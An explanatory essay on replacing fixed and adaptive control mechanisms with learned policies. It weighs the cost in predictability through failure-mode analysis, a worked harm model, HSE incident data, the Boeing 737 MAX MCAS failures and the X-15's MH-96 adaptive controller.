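# Replacing Fixed Control Mechanisms with Learned Ones: The Cost in Predictability and How to Weigh It

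## Fixed, adaptive and learned controllers

A controller is a device or program that measures some quantity in a machine, compares it with a target value and acts to bring the two together. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control all contain one. Most are *fixed mechanisms*, in which the designers set the response to every input in advance through relay wiring, a table of values or a formula. Engineers now replace some of these with *learned policies*, which are mappings from sensor readings to actions that a computer learns from data or by trial and error. A learned policy may fail less often than the mechanism it replaces, but it may also fail in ways that nobody documented beforehand and that the alarms, maintenance schedule and operators' training may not cover. Designers and regulators have to decide whether that loss of predictability should count against a replacement, and how heavily.

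### Four controllers for one tank

Water runs into a tank through a valve and out through a hole in the base, and the surface should stand at 30 centimetres. A sensor measures the level. The controller subtracts the reading from the wanted value (the *set point*) and moves the valve according to the difference (the *error*). Moving the valve changes the level, which changes the error, so the controller moves the valve again. This cycle is a *feedback loop*. It works even if the designer doesn't know everything about the tank. If the hole wears wider, the level drops, the error grows and the valve opens further. Two tanks in cascade are the most common test system for deep reinforcement learning in process control, according to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024).

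The physics fits on one line. If *h* is the level, *A* the cross-section of the tank, *u* the valve opening, *K* the inflow per unit of opening, *a* the area of the hole and *g* the acceleration of gravity, then

A · dh/dt = K · u − a · √(2gh).

The simplest controller for this tank is a float switch. When the level falls below one mark, the float closes a contact and the valve opens fully. When the level passes a slightly higher mark, the contact opens and the valve shuts completely. The level therefore keeps rising and falling between the two marks.

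A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law moves the valve smoothly. With *e* for the error, it computes

u = k_p · e + k_i · ∫e dt + k_d · de/dt,

where the three constants are the *gains*. The proportional term alone leaves the tank a little low, because the valve must stay partly open to replace the escaping water and this term opens it only while some error remains. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give figures for a sluggish textbook process: gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave steady errors of 50, 33 and 17 percent, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. The integral term cures the steady error. As long as any error persists, the accumulated sum keeps growing and the valve keeps moving, so the tank can come to rest only where the error is zero. The derivative term extrapolates the error a short way ahead and damps the swings. The law is old and everywhere. Åström and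 Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used it.

Fixed gains that suit one level in the tank may be too weak or too strong at another. Outflow grows with the square root of the level, so the same small turn of the valve shifts the settled level twice as far at 40 centimetres as at 10. An *adaptive controller* changes its own settings while it runs, using a rule its designers wrote. *Control-oriented meta-learning* (2022) describes it as a controller with adjustable parameters, paired with an adaptation law. One common type, the self-tuning regulator, has two loops, according to the trade magazine Machine Design. The inner loop is ordinary feedback. The outer loop uses recent readings to estimate how the process is responding, then recalculates the inner loop's coefficients.

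A learned policy replaces the hand-chosen law. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, trained one for a laboratory rig in which a pump feeds an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The controller must hold the level in the lower tank. They put the physics above into a simulator. Every two simulated seconds, a neural network received both levels, the set point and the accumulated error, and its output was added to that of a crude proportional law to set the pump voltage. The reward was the negative squared error, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network's weights by trial and error to raise the total reward. Nobody knew the exact size of the holes or strength of the pump, so the simulator drew new values from a range each time. The proportional law gave training a starting point; without it, the network needed more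 than 200,000 steps just to match that untuned law.

Then training stopped and the network ran the real tanks. It held the set points despite noisy sensors, even when the researchers opened a switch that let water escape from the upper tank, a disturbance absent from the simulator. In an earlier attempt, they had trained the network on a single simulated tank. It learned gains that were exactly right for that tank, so it made no use of the accumulated error, although the researchers had supplied it as an input. The accumulated error became useful only when the network was trained on a range of simulated tanks.

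| Controller | Settled at design time | Drawn from data | Open to change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Float switch | The two marks | Nothing | Nothing, apart from wear |
| PID law | The formula and its three gains | At most, test readings that helped an engineer pick the gains | The accumulated error; the gains stay put |
| Adaptive controller | The formula, the retuning rule and any limits on the gain | Live readings from the tank | The gain |
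| Frozen network | Inputs, reward, size of the network, range of simulated tanks, starting law | Every weight, and through the weights the response to each level | The accumulated error; the weights stay put |

The last column groups the frozen network with the PID law. Given the same inputs, the network will return the same output in ten years as it does today. It differs from the PID law in that no designer chose its response to any particular level. The adaptive controller's behaviour does change in use, but it changes by a rule that somebody wrote and can read.

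Real products can combine these types of controller. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a trained agent adjusts the gains of a proportional-integral law several times as the actuator moves. The inner law is standard, but the rule that picks the gains came from training, so for predicting failures the controller belongs with the learned policies. Some policies also keep learning after installation, though *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes the more usual practice in robotics as training in simulation at the design stage and then deploying on hardware. The hardware never exactly matches the simulator. On the Uppsala rig, for example, *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) mentions that the real upper tank could overflow and spill part of its water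 into the lower one. Engineers call such differences the *sim-to-real gap*, and they can make a policy fail. Xu and Tran (2026) report in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that their first learned controller for swinging a pole upright on a cart failed on the physical machine.

### What the learned policy replaces

A learned policy can replace a fixed device, hand-written software or a person. These fail in different ways, so the baseline for comparison depends on which one the policy replaces.

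A fixed device that a learned policy might replace has a short list of faults, such as stuck floats, welded contacts and weakened springs, and decades of maintenance records often document them. Replacing a fixed control law is similar. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) makes a learned policy the primary controller of the plasma's height in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The study rightly compares the policy in simulation with a PID law and a linear-quadratic regulator (a law computed from a linear model of the plant), using the same plant and actuator limits for all three.

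Software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes present from the start, and reviewers look for them by checking the program against a written specification. A learned component has no such document, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes its specification as a set of training examples. The same report notes that the module that plans a self-driving car's path may use conventional planning methods or reinforcement learning. A team that switches from conventional planning to reinforcement learning gives up a program that people could read line by line, even if it still had bugs.

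Human operators lose track of the situation, miss warning signs and take wrong actions. They also fail in ways nobody listed, so replacing an operator with a learned policy may reduce predictability only a little, but it may also remove the operator's ability to improvise. The National Academies report describes a drone race in which a learned policy outflew earlier control methods and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When a small change to the track took the policy outside its training conditions, human champions beat it easily.

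Evidence that a learned controller outperforms one baseline does not show that it outperforms another. If learned driving software crashes less often than human drivers, that supports replacing the drivers, but it does not settle whether a learned policy should also replace the car's fixed emergency braking system. In many plants the operator is the backup for the automatic controller, so a project that replaces both removes the controller and its backup at the same time.

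### The vocabulary of safety engineering

*Harm* is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. If the tank holds acid, for example, acid rising to the rim is a hazard. *Risk* combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a rare catastrophe and a frequent minor accident can have comparable risk. No system has zero risk. The National Academies committee considers a system safe if its risk is below the level society accepts for that use. This level differs, for example, between a passenger aircraft and the same aircraft in military service.

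A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a component or system can fail, described well enough to plan for. One failure mode of the float switch is a float stuck in the low position. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list the failure modes of each component and trace the effect of each one on the whole system. The stuck float keeps the contact closed, so the valve stays open and the acid overflows. The analysts can then add a second switch near the rim that shuts a separate valve, or an overflow pipe that makes the fault harmless.

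A *safety integrity level* (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The committee's examples are traffic lights at an intersection, which could require SIL 1, and an aircraft's electronic flight controls, which would need SIL 4. A higher level usually requires more redundancy, more testing and tighter limits on design and use. The results go into a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

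All of this work begins with a list of what can go wrong. A failure is a *listed failure* if analysts identified its mode before the system went into use, and an *unlisted failure* otherwise. The switch near the rim protects against an unlisted failure only by luck or because its designers left a generous margin. Listing the possible failures is harder for the neural network on the tank, because it has no float that can stick and can return a harmful pump voltage while every part of it works exactly as trained.

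### The promise and the reserve

Engineers accept this difficulty because hand-written rules cannot cover every situation. Such rules work well in what the National Academies committee calls closed worlds, environments that are fully mapped and modelled. A driverless car, however, encounters unmapped streets, unfamiliar vehicles and kinds of obstacles its makers never saw. The committee names flexibility in such open worlds as a key reason for considering machine learning in safety-critical systems. Deep learning has also outperformed hand-built methods at recognising camera images, cutting the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, from 26 percent to less than 3 percent.

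The other attraction of learned controllers is better performance, which does not require an open world. Zhang and colleagues stress that an ordinary PID law could have controlled their tanks. They built their method for processes like waste-water neutralisation, where the effect of a dose of acid on the pH changes sharply with the state of the mixture and an unknown buffering capacity shifts over time. Across 500 simulated versions of that process, the learned policy settled on the set point while a proportional-integral law overshot badly. The comparison somewhat favours the learned policy because the proportional-integral law had not been tuned. In hardware tests on the hydraulic actuator, learned gain adjustment tracked the desired force more closely than fixed gains for every test signal except the one at 0.5 hertz.

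Safety engineers have been cautious about these results, and the committee explains why. An error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, while current methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The committee considers that gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures are not directly comparable, because one counts wrong labels per image while engineers usually state the other per hour of operation, and a single mislabelled image need not cause an accident. But no plausible conversion closes a gap of seven powers of ten, so the committee concludes that the surrounding system must allow for a learned component being wrong fairly often. Many current safety standards do not address machine learning directly, and some forbid certain uses of it.

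The committee's main finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities "have different methods, standards, and cultures". It sees very little contact between them, and it criticises machine learning researchers for appearing ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks. It also acknowledges that much of the established knowledge about software safeguards does not fit components built without a specification. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe a similar divide between control theorists and reinforcement learning researchers, who work on the same problem with different goals.

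The tank illustrates how the goals differ. A control theorist wants a proof that the level returns to its resting value from any starting point. For a proportional law the proof is short. When the level is above rest, more water leaves than enters, so the level falls, and when it is below rest the reverse happens. The squared distance from rest therefore never grows. A quantity with this property is called a *Lyapunov function*, and the proof based on it covers every level, including those nobody tested. The proof holds only while the equation describes the tank, which it stops doing if a valve jams. A reinforcement learning researcher maximises expected reward, an average over the situations visited in training. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of reinforcement learning without a model of the plant as "none intrinsic", though engineers can add some, for instance with a filter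 that corrects unsafe actions. Zhang and colleagues, whose network ran the real tanks without trouble, left the study of its stability for later work.

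## What makes a failure predictable, and how far fixed mechanisms qualify

The frozen network on the laboratory tank returns the same pump voltage every time it receives the same readings. In that respect it is perfectly predictable, yet nobody can write down the readings at which its voltage would be wrong. Engineers use the word "predictable" for at least five properties, and a controller can have some of them without the others:

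- determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output;
- a known failure rate, such as two failures per million hours;
- a known list of failure modes;
- known triggering conditions, meaning the circumstances that bring each failure on;
- known consequences, meaning what a failure does to the rest of the system and the people near it.

### A relay, a network and a Mars lander

A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes. Suppose a relay controls the power to the tank's inlet valve. Its contacts can weld together, dirt can hold them apart, or the coil can burn out. Service records from thousands of similar relays show how often each fault occurs, and the wiring diagram shows what each fault does to the valve. Nobody can say when a particular relay will fail, and a failing relay is not deterministic, because the signal that opened its contacts yesterday may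 leave them welded shut today. This matters little to a maintenance manager, who can use the fault rates and types to set a test interval, keep spares and wire a second relay in series.

A frozen neural network has the opposite profile. The National Academies report describes how researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a school bus and gave it to AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular for image recognition. AlexNet labelled the picture an ostrich, although a person sees no difference between the two photographs. The error is completely repeatable. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to many of them add up to a large change, enough to move the picture across the boundary the network learned between buses and ostriches. The pattern was designed to cause this error, so the example doesn't show how often ordinary photographs would do the same.

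The committee is more broadly concerned with ordinary inputs. Every image is far from every other when measured pixel by pixel, so engineers struggle to define which inputs the training data cover. Engineers also have difficulty telling, with existing methods, whether a new input is covered. The average error rate on a test set applies only to situations like those in the set.

The third case is a fixed program with a fault that nobody has found. Slides published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency summarise the loss of the European lander Schiaparelli in 2016. Its parachute opened 11 kilometres above Mars. At 3.7 kilometres, the unit that measures the craft's motion reached the limit of its range. The software then calculated that the lander was below the ground, so it released the parachute and switched off the thrusters. Every component had operated as designed, but the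 lander hit the surface at 300 kilometres per hour, and it was built to withstand only 10.

| Property | Relay | Frozen network | Fixed program with an undiscovered fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input, same output | Not once a part has failed | Yes | Yes |
| Failure rate | Well measured | An average over test situations | Unknown, and perhaps zero in every test so far |
| Failure modes | Listed | Mostly unlisted | This one unlisted until someone finds it |
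| Triggering conditions | Wear and overload, but no date | Mostly unknown | Unknown, though a reader could work them out from the code |
| Consequences | Traceable on the wiring diagram | Bounded by what the pump can do | Bounded by what the craft's actuators can do |

The network does better in the last row than in the others. In the tank system, the network can only set the pump voltage between zero and the maximum, so an analyst can work out the effect of the worst voltage without knowing why the network would produce it. A car's steering and brakes also have limits, but the harm from a wrong steering angle depends on where people are standing.

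Safety engineers make a similar division between *random* hardware failures, which come from wear and chance, and *systematic* ones. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), following the older industrial standard IEC 61508, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or a similar factor. Both the lander's fault and the network's errors are systematic.

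Random and systematic failures need different defences. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, recommends reliable hardware, redundancy and regular testing against random failures. For systematic failures, it recommends a controlled design process and *diversity*, meaning separate protections built on different technology. Two identical relays rarely fail in the same week, so a spare is useful. A spare copy of a neural network or of the lander's program loses most of that value because both copies are deterministic and will fail at the same instant if they receive the same input.

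According to ISO/IEC, functional safety focused on random hardware failures until software began to take over safety functions, and then turned to systematic failures. Engineers have since learned much about avoiding systematic failures in ordinary software, but much of that knowledge assumes a written specification, which a learned function lacks. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, writes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal operation nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. He also observes that a neural network inside a control loop apparently has to be accurate on every input in its operating envelope.

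### The grid in ISO 21448

Carmakers had to deal with this problem early, because a car with no electronic fault can still mistake a shadow for an obstacle. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers such hazards. The standard's term for the underlying weakness is a *functional insufficiency*. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines this as either a gap in the requirements or a technical limit of the system, which leads to hazardous behaviour only in specific circumstances, called the *triggering condition*. For example, a camera that cannot see into low sun has an insufficiency all year round, and the triggering condition is driving west on a clear evening.

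The standard classifies every relevant driving scenario by whether the development team knows about it and whether it makes the vehicle behave hazardously.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: the team evaluates the risk and changes the function until the risk is acceptable | Area 1: the vehicle copes, and the team knows it |
| Unknown | Area 3: the team searches for such scenarios and estimates the risk that remains | Area 4: the vehicle copes with situations that nobody considered |

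An earlier version labelled the columns "unsafe" and "safe", as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) does. Older methods dealt with failures that analysts could name. According to the white paper, the approach is original in explicitly addressing scenarios that are both unknown and unsafe.

In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out that the size of an area in the grid represents the number of scenarios in it. A smaller area 3 therefore does not necessarily mean a safer car, because risk also depends on how often drivers meet each scenario and how badly people get hurt. A team could remove a thousand rare scenarios from area 3 and leave one that occurs every rainy night. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard provides no method for determining how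 large the hazardous set is, though it suggests sixteen ways to evaluate the remaining risk.

The grid mainly covers triggering conditions and consequences. It does not cover determinism, and it includes rates only through the probability of meeting a scenario. A failure that begins in area 3 is usually unlisted, but it can be listed later. The standard requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process before release, so that when a car on the road meets an unforeseen hazard, the team can evaluate it and move it into area 2. Whether a failure counts as listed therefore depends on the date. It also depends on whose list is used, because a failure mode that the manufacturer has analysed may be entirely new to the driver.

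ISO 21448 also has an exemption that bears on fixed mechanisms. ISO does not intend the standard for existing functions whose design and verification methods are well established and well trusted, and gives airbags and dynamic stability control as examples.

### Predictability cost

Most alarms, inspections and emergency drills address listed failures. The *predictability cost* of a replacement is the extra harm we should expect because more of the failures are unlisted and these defences miss them.

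Suppose a plant's fixed controller has 2 dangerous failures per 1,000 plant-years. All of them are listed, and safeguards stop 90 percent. A learned controller has only 1 per 1,000 plant-years, but half of its dangerous failures are unlisted. Safeguards stop 90 percent of the listed failures and 20 percent of the unlisted ones.

| Per 1,000 plant-years | Fixed controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
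| Dangerous failures | 2 | 1 |
| Listed failures that get through | 2 × 10% = 0.20 | 0.5 × 10% = 0.05 |
| Unlisted failures that get through | 0 | 0.5 × 80% = 0.40 |
| Total that get through | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Half as many failures produce more than twice the harm. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these four quantities together for a real controller. The 90 percent is similar in order of magnitude to HSE's assumption that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. The 20 percent is a guess, set above zero because some safeguards respond to an effect whatever its cause. For example, a high-level switch trips on a slowly rising level even if nobody foresaw why it would rise.

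In general, let *N* be the number of dangerous failures, *u* the unlisted share, *s* the share of listed failures that safeguards stop and *t* the share of unlisted failures that they stop. The number that get through is

H = N · [(1 − u)(1 − s) + u(1 − t)].

With the subscript 0 for the fixed controller and 1 for the learned one, the predictability cost is

C = N₁ · (u₁ − u₀) · (s − t).

In the example this is 1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Had the learned controller's failures all been listed, only 0.10 would have got through, a saving of 0.10 on the fixed controller's 0.20. The cost of 0.35 outweighs the saving and leaves the plant 0.25 worse off. (The calculation treats every failure that gets through as equally harmful and assumes that both controllers have the same safeguards around them.)

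The learned controller breaks even if one of its numbers improves enough. With everything else unchanged, harm is equal when:

- the unlisted share falls from a half to one seventh, about 14 percent;
- or total failures fall from 1 to 0.44 per 1,000 plant-years, less than a quarter of the fixed controller's rate;
- or safeguards stop 70 percent of unlisted failures instead of 20 percent.

The plants with the most to lose from switching to a learned controller are those with the best safeguards against the old controller's failures. With no safeguards, *s* and *t* would both be zero, predictability would have no value, and the learned controller would be better, with 1 failure to the fixed controller's 2. If safeguards stopped 99 percent of listed failures, 0.02 failures would get through with the fixed controller and about 0.41 with the learned one, twenty times as many.

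The comparison also changes if the fixed controller has unlisted failures of its own. When these make up about 18 percent of its failures, it lets through as much harm as the learned one.

### The argument in five premises

The case for counting unpredictability against a replacement runs as follows.

1. Fixed mechanisms fail rarely and in listed ways.
2. Learned replacements fail in unlisted ways.
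3. Testing before use cannot show that these unlisted failures are rare enough.
4. Safeguards do not reliably stop them.
5. An unlisted failure should count for more than a listed one of equal expected harm.

Therefore a lower measured failure rate does not by itself justify the replacement.

According to the first two premises, *u* is low before the exchange and high after it. This increase does damage only if there is a gap between *s* and *t*, which comes from the premise about safeguards. The premise about testing is there to meet the objection that a careful team could measure the unlisted failures and show that they hardly ever happen. It rests on the statistics of events too rare to appear in a test.

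The fifth premise is a judgement about what should count, while the others are claims about machines. The argument can work without it, because in the worked example the learned controller has the higher expected harm even when surprise is given no extra weight. The fifth premise matters when expected harms are equal or when nobody can estimate them.

The conclusion permits the replacement when the team has evidence about the unlisted share and the safeguards as well as the headline failure rate. People who accept all five premises can still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

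### Evidence that fixed mechanisms fail in listed ways

Much of the support for the first premise comes from *fail-safe* design, in which the most common faults leave the plant in a safe state. On the tank, a spring closes the inlet valve when the power goes off. The high-level switch carries current while the level is normal and interrupts it when the tank is full, so a broken wire has the same effect as a full tank. Either fault stops production without causing a spill. Because the designers have determined what such a fault will do, they do not need to predict when it will occur.

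This works only where a system can reach a safe state passively. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't be made safe by shutting it down. HSE contrasts passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, with active ones, such as injecting a chemical to stop a reaction or starting emergency cooling. Active protection depends heavily on electricity, compressed air and other utilities, so losing one supply can disable several protections at once.

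Fail-safe design also leaves some faults hidden. A shutdown valve that has rusted open causes no trouble until it has to close. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use a tank to explain how engineers handle such faults. An ordinary controller fills the tank, and a separate level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve stand by to prevent overfilling. Engineers measure the risk by the *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the chance that the protective system will not work when needed.

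The calculation is short. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and staff test the device at intervals of τ hours. If λτ is small, it is roughly the probability that the device fails at some point between two tests. The failure is equally likely to fall early or late in the interval, so on average the device is dead for half of it before the test reveals the fault. Hence

PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

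With 2 failures per million hours and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0088, so the device would fail to respond to about one demand in 114. According to a reliability assessment from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs, IEC 61508 places PFDs from 0.001 up to 0.01 in safety integrity level 2 for protective functions that seldom have to act. That range applies to the whole function, including sensor, logic and valve. According to the same assessment, a single module should account for no more than a tenth of the range, which means a PFD of 0.001 or lower. The device's PFD would be almost nine times that limit.

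Using the same failure rate and test interval, Lundteigen and Rausand find that a single device passes about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a hidden failure. A site with 25 such devices would find one roughly every second year. That is often enough to keep the rate under review, though most operators will never see an accident from such a failure. A maintenance team can also choose its level of risk, because testing twice as often halves the PFD.

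Periodic testing does not control a frozen network's learned errors in this way. The weights do not wear out, and a yearly test with the same inputs returns the same outputs, so passing it again does not make those errors less likely. The formula still applies to the hardware that runs the network, which does wear out.

The formula assumes that a test reveals every hidden failure. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) consider this assumption overly optimistic for many applications. A realistic test might require operators to drive the plant towards the condition that the device guards against, which can be dangerous.

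HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented failure rates for a shutdown valve: 0.005 per year for a solenoid that fails to vent, 0.004 for a valve that sticks open, 0.001 for one that closes incompletely and 0.006, the largest, for "Other unknown failures". With a full test every four years, the probability of failure on demand is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which moves the valve part of the way, catches the solenoid fault and the sticking and lowers that probability to 0.015. More frequent partial tests cannot lower it below 0.014, because they never detect incomplete closing or the unknown failures.

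So even in an example about one valve, the regulator assigns over a third of the failures to modes that it does not name. This does not refute the premise, because the full test checks whether the valve closes, whatever might stop it, and so catches the unknown failures too. For a device with one simple job, a functional test can partly replace a complete list of failure modes.

Redundancy protects less than it appears to, because one cause can disable several components at once. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors with two-out-of-three voting, each with one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test. If the sensors failed independently, the group's PFD would be below 0.0001. If one failure in ten comes from a cause common to all three, such as a wrong calibration, the PFD rises to about 0.0005, and common causes account for about 87 percent of it. Engineers are much less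 certain of that one-in-ten share than of a single sensor's failure rate.

### Evidence against

The best-known evidence against the premise is *Out of control* (2003), in which the same regulator, HSE, analyses the causes of incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* breaks down the 34 incidents by primary cause.

| Primary cause | Share of the 34 incidents |
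|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification accounts for the largest share of the incidents, about fifteen. Together with design and installation, it accounts for 65 percent, all of them failures that people had built in before operation began. The λτ/2 formula covers none of these. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995, long before learned controllers were common in industry, so it describes failures of the older technology. HSE maintains that the findings remain valid despite later technical advances.

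A sample of incidents overstates how common such failures are, though, because it includes only failures that got past the safeguards. The worked example allows a rough correction. Suppose that all the specification failures were unlisted, that the rest were listed, and that safeguards stopped 90 percent of listed failures and 20 percent of unlisted ones. Unlisted failures would then need to be only about 9 percent of all failures to make up 44 percent of the incidents. The fixed controller would still beat the learned one, because it loses its advantage only when unlisted failures reach 18 percent of all failures. If every failure built in before operation counts as unlisted, that share is 19 percent, and the two controllers perform about equally well. Both results depend heavily on the invented stop rates, and 34 incidents are a small sample, but the results suggest that the fixed mechanism's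 advantage is less secure than the premise implies.

HSE also describes many of the defects as obvious and preventable. An analyst with more time, or with a colleague to check the work, could have listed them, whereas reading the network's weights would not have revealed AlexNet's ostrich error. The failures of many fixed mechanisms are *listable* even where nobody has finished the list, and a plant owner can reduce the unlisted share by paying for a better analysis.

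Simplicity alone does not guarantee a good list. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the process-safety book *What Went Wrong?*, describes a low-pressure alarm on a site's firefighting water supply. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. The alarm correctly detected pressure, but its designers had wanted it to detect whether water was available.

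The Boeing 737 MAX is the gravest example. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a fixed rule that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It operated in manual flight with the flaps up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high, and it took that angle from a single sensor. MCAS activated on false readings in two flights, which crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019). The Indonesian investigation found that a replacement sensor on the first aircraft had not been properly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

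AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, quotes the Indonesian finding that Boeing's hazard analysis included this failure, unintended stabiliser movement commanded by MCAS. Boeing rated its effect as "Major", a rating that did not require a more rigorous analysis. During development Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement.

Boeing misjudged the consequences of false MCAS activations. Following regulators' guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, and it did not examine repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. MCAS did activate repeatedly. FAA (2021), the American aviation regulator's summary of its review, begins its conclusions with two safety issues, the reliance on one sensor and a reset that generated repeated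 commands. The crews also faced several alarms at once. The chairman of the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, said they "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

The pilots were the safeguard, but their list of failures differed from Boeing's. AirInsight notes that MCAS was absent from their manuals, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for it. In the terms of the worked example, the MCAS failure was listed, but its *s* was far below 90 percent.

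MCAS was only part of the explanation. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors that the Indonesian investigators named, and removing any of them would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Two accidents on one aircraft type also don't establish how often fixed rules fail in general. But they do show that a fixed response is not enough to make a failure manageable, because MCAS was deterministic, its rule would fit in a paragraph, and the hazard analysis included its failure mode.

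The fixed rule still had an advantage when it needed repair. Once investigators had traced the fault, Boeing could state the change in one sentence: MCAS would compare both angle-of-attack sensors, as World of Aviation reported. An engineer can read a rule like this and check how the change affects every case it covers. By contrast, retraining a network to correct one error can alter its responses to other inputs.

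### Which fixed mechanisms satisfy the premise

The evidence supports the first premise only for some fixed mechanisms. A float switch, a relay interlock or a spring-closed valve qualifies if it measures the quantity that matters, its common faults lead to a safe state, and staff regularly test its whole function. These conditions exclude the water alarm, which doesn't measure the quantity that matters, and any valve that nobody can fully test. Long service in similar conditions also helps, because the records then include failure modes that no analyst would have thought of.

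A PID controller on a well-understood process fails in mostly predictable ways. It has one measurement, three gains and a formula, so an engineer can calculate how it responds to a stuck sensor. But if the owner changes the pump or the liquid, gains that suited the old process may make the new one unstable. A fifth of the incidents HSE examined came from changes after commissioning.

A large program's failures are not predictable simply because people wrote it. The lander's software and MCAS both depended on assumptions about sensors, and MCAS also depended on assumptions about pilots. Both failed because of those assumptions, although the code ran as written. Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem when plants began replacing analogue equipment with digital. HSE advises designers to prefer simple technical solutions to complex ones, and notes that IEC 61508 sets stricter requirements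 for subsystems without well-defined behaviour, giving programmable systems as its example.

The argument that a learned policy fails less predictably than a fixed mechanism is strongest when the policy would replace a tested, single-purpose protective device. When it would replace a large hand-written program, the team has to estimate how many of that program's failures are unlisted before counting the learned policy's unlisted failures against it.

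## Self-adjusting controllers before deep learning

The claim that learned replacements fail in ways nobody listed in advance can be tested on adaptive controllers from the 1960s. These controllers are only partly learned, because their designers wrote the rule for adjusting the gain. But the gain at any moment comes from measurements, not from an engineer's choice. If settings that nobody chose are enough to cause unlisted failures, adaptive controllers should have had such failures long before neural networks did.

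### The MH-96 on the X-15

The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew at six times the speed of sound and climbed to 108 kilometres. The pressure of the oncoming air ranged from almost nothing to about 90 kilopascals, so a tail movement that had no effect at the top of a flight turned the aircraft sharply at lower altitudes. A fixed gain could not suit both conditions equally well.

Two of the three X-15s had fixed-gain dampers. The third, X-15-3, flew from December 1961 with the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell. In pitch, the controller passed the pilot's stick movement through a simple lag of half a second to calculate the turning rate the designers wanted. A gyroscope measured the actual rate, and the controller multiplied the difference between the two rates by the gain and moved the tail accordingly. The higher the gain, the more closely the aircraft followed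 the wanted rate in thick or thin air. The upper limit was the *critical gain*, at which the tail servo began to oscillate on its own.

The MH-96 located this limit by staying close to it. Two engineers at the NASA centre that flew the aircraft, Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the mechanism:

1. A filter picked out any oscillation near the servo loop's natural frequency.
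2. A rectifier turned the size of that oscillation into a voltage.
3. A circuit compared the voltage with a fixed reference.
4. Motors lowered the gain if the oscillation was too large and raised it if it was too small.

The tail therefore trembled slightly for much of the flight, and the controller measured this tremor, so it needed no readings of airspeed or altitude. As the air thinned and the tail became less effective, the controller raised the gain to compensate.

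The X-15's adaptive controller worked well on most of its 65 flights, though the last was fatal. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), only two persistent component failures affected its performance. The main benefit came on re-entry, where the high gain damped out swings before the air pressure built up. With fixed gains, the swings often lasted into the phase when a pilot's attempts to correct them could make them worse. One pilot called the adaptive aircraft "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry. In other phases, pilots rated the two kinds of controller about equally, and Thompson and Welsh doubted that operational aircraft needed an adaptive one.

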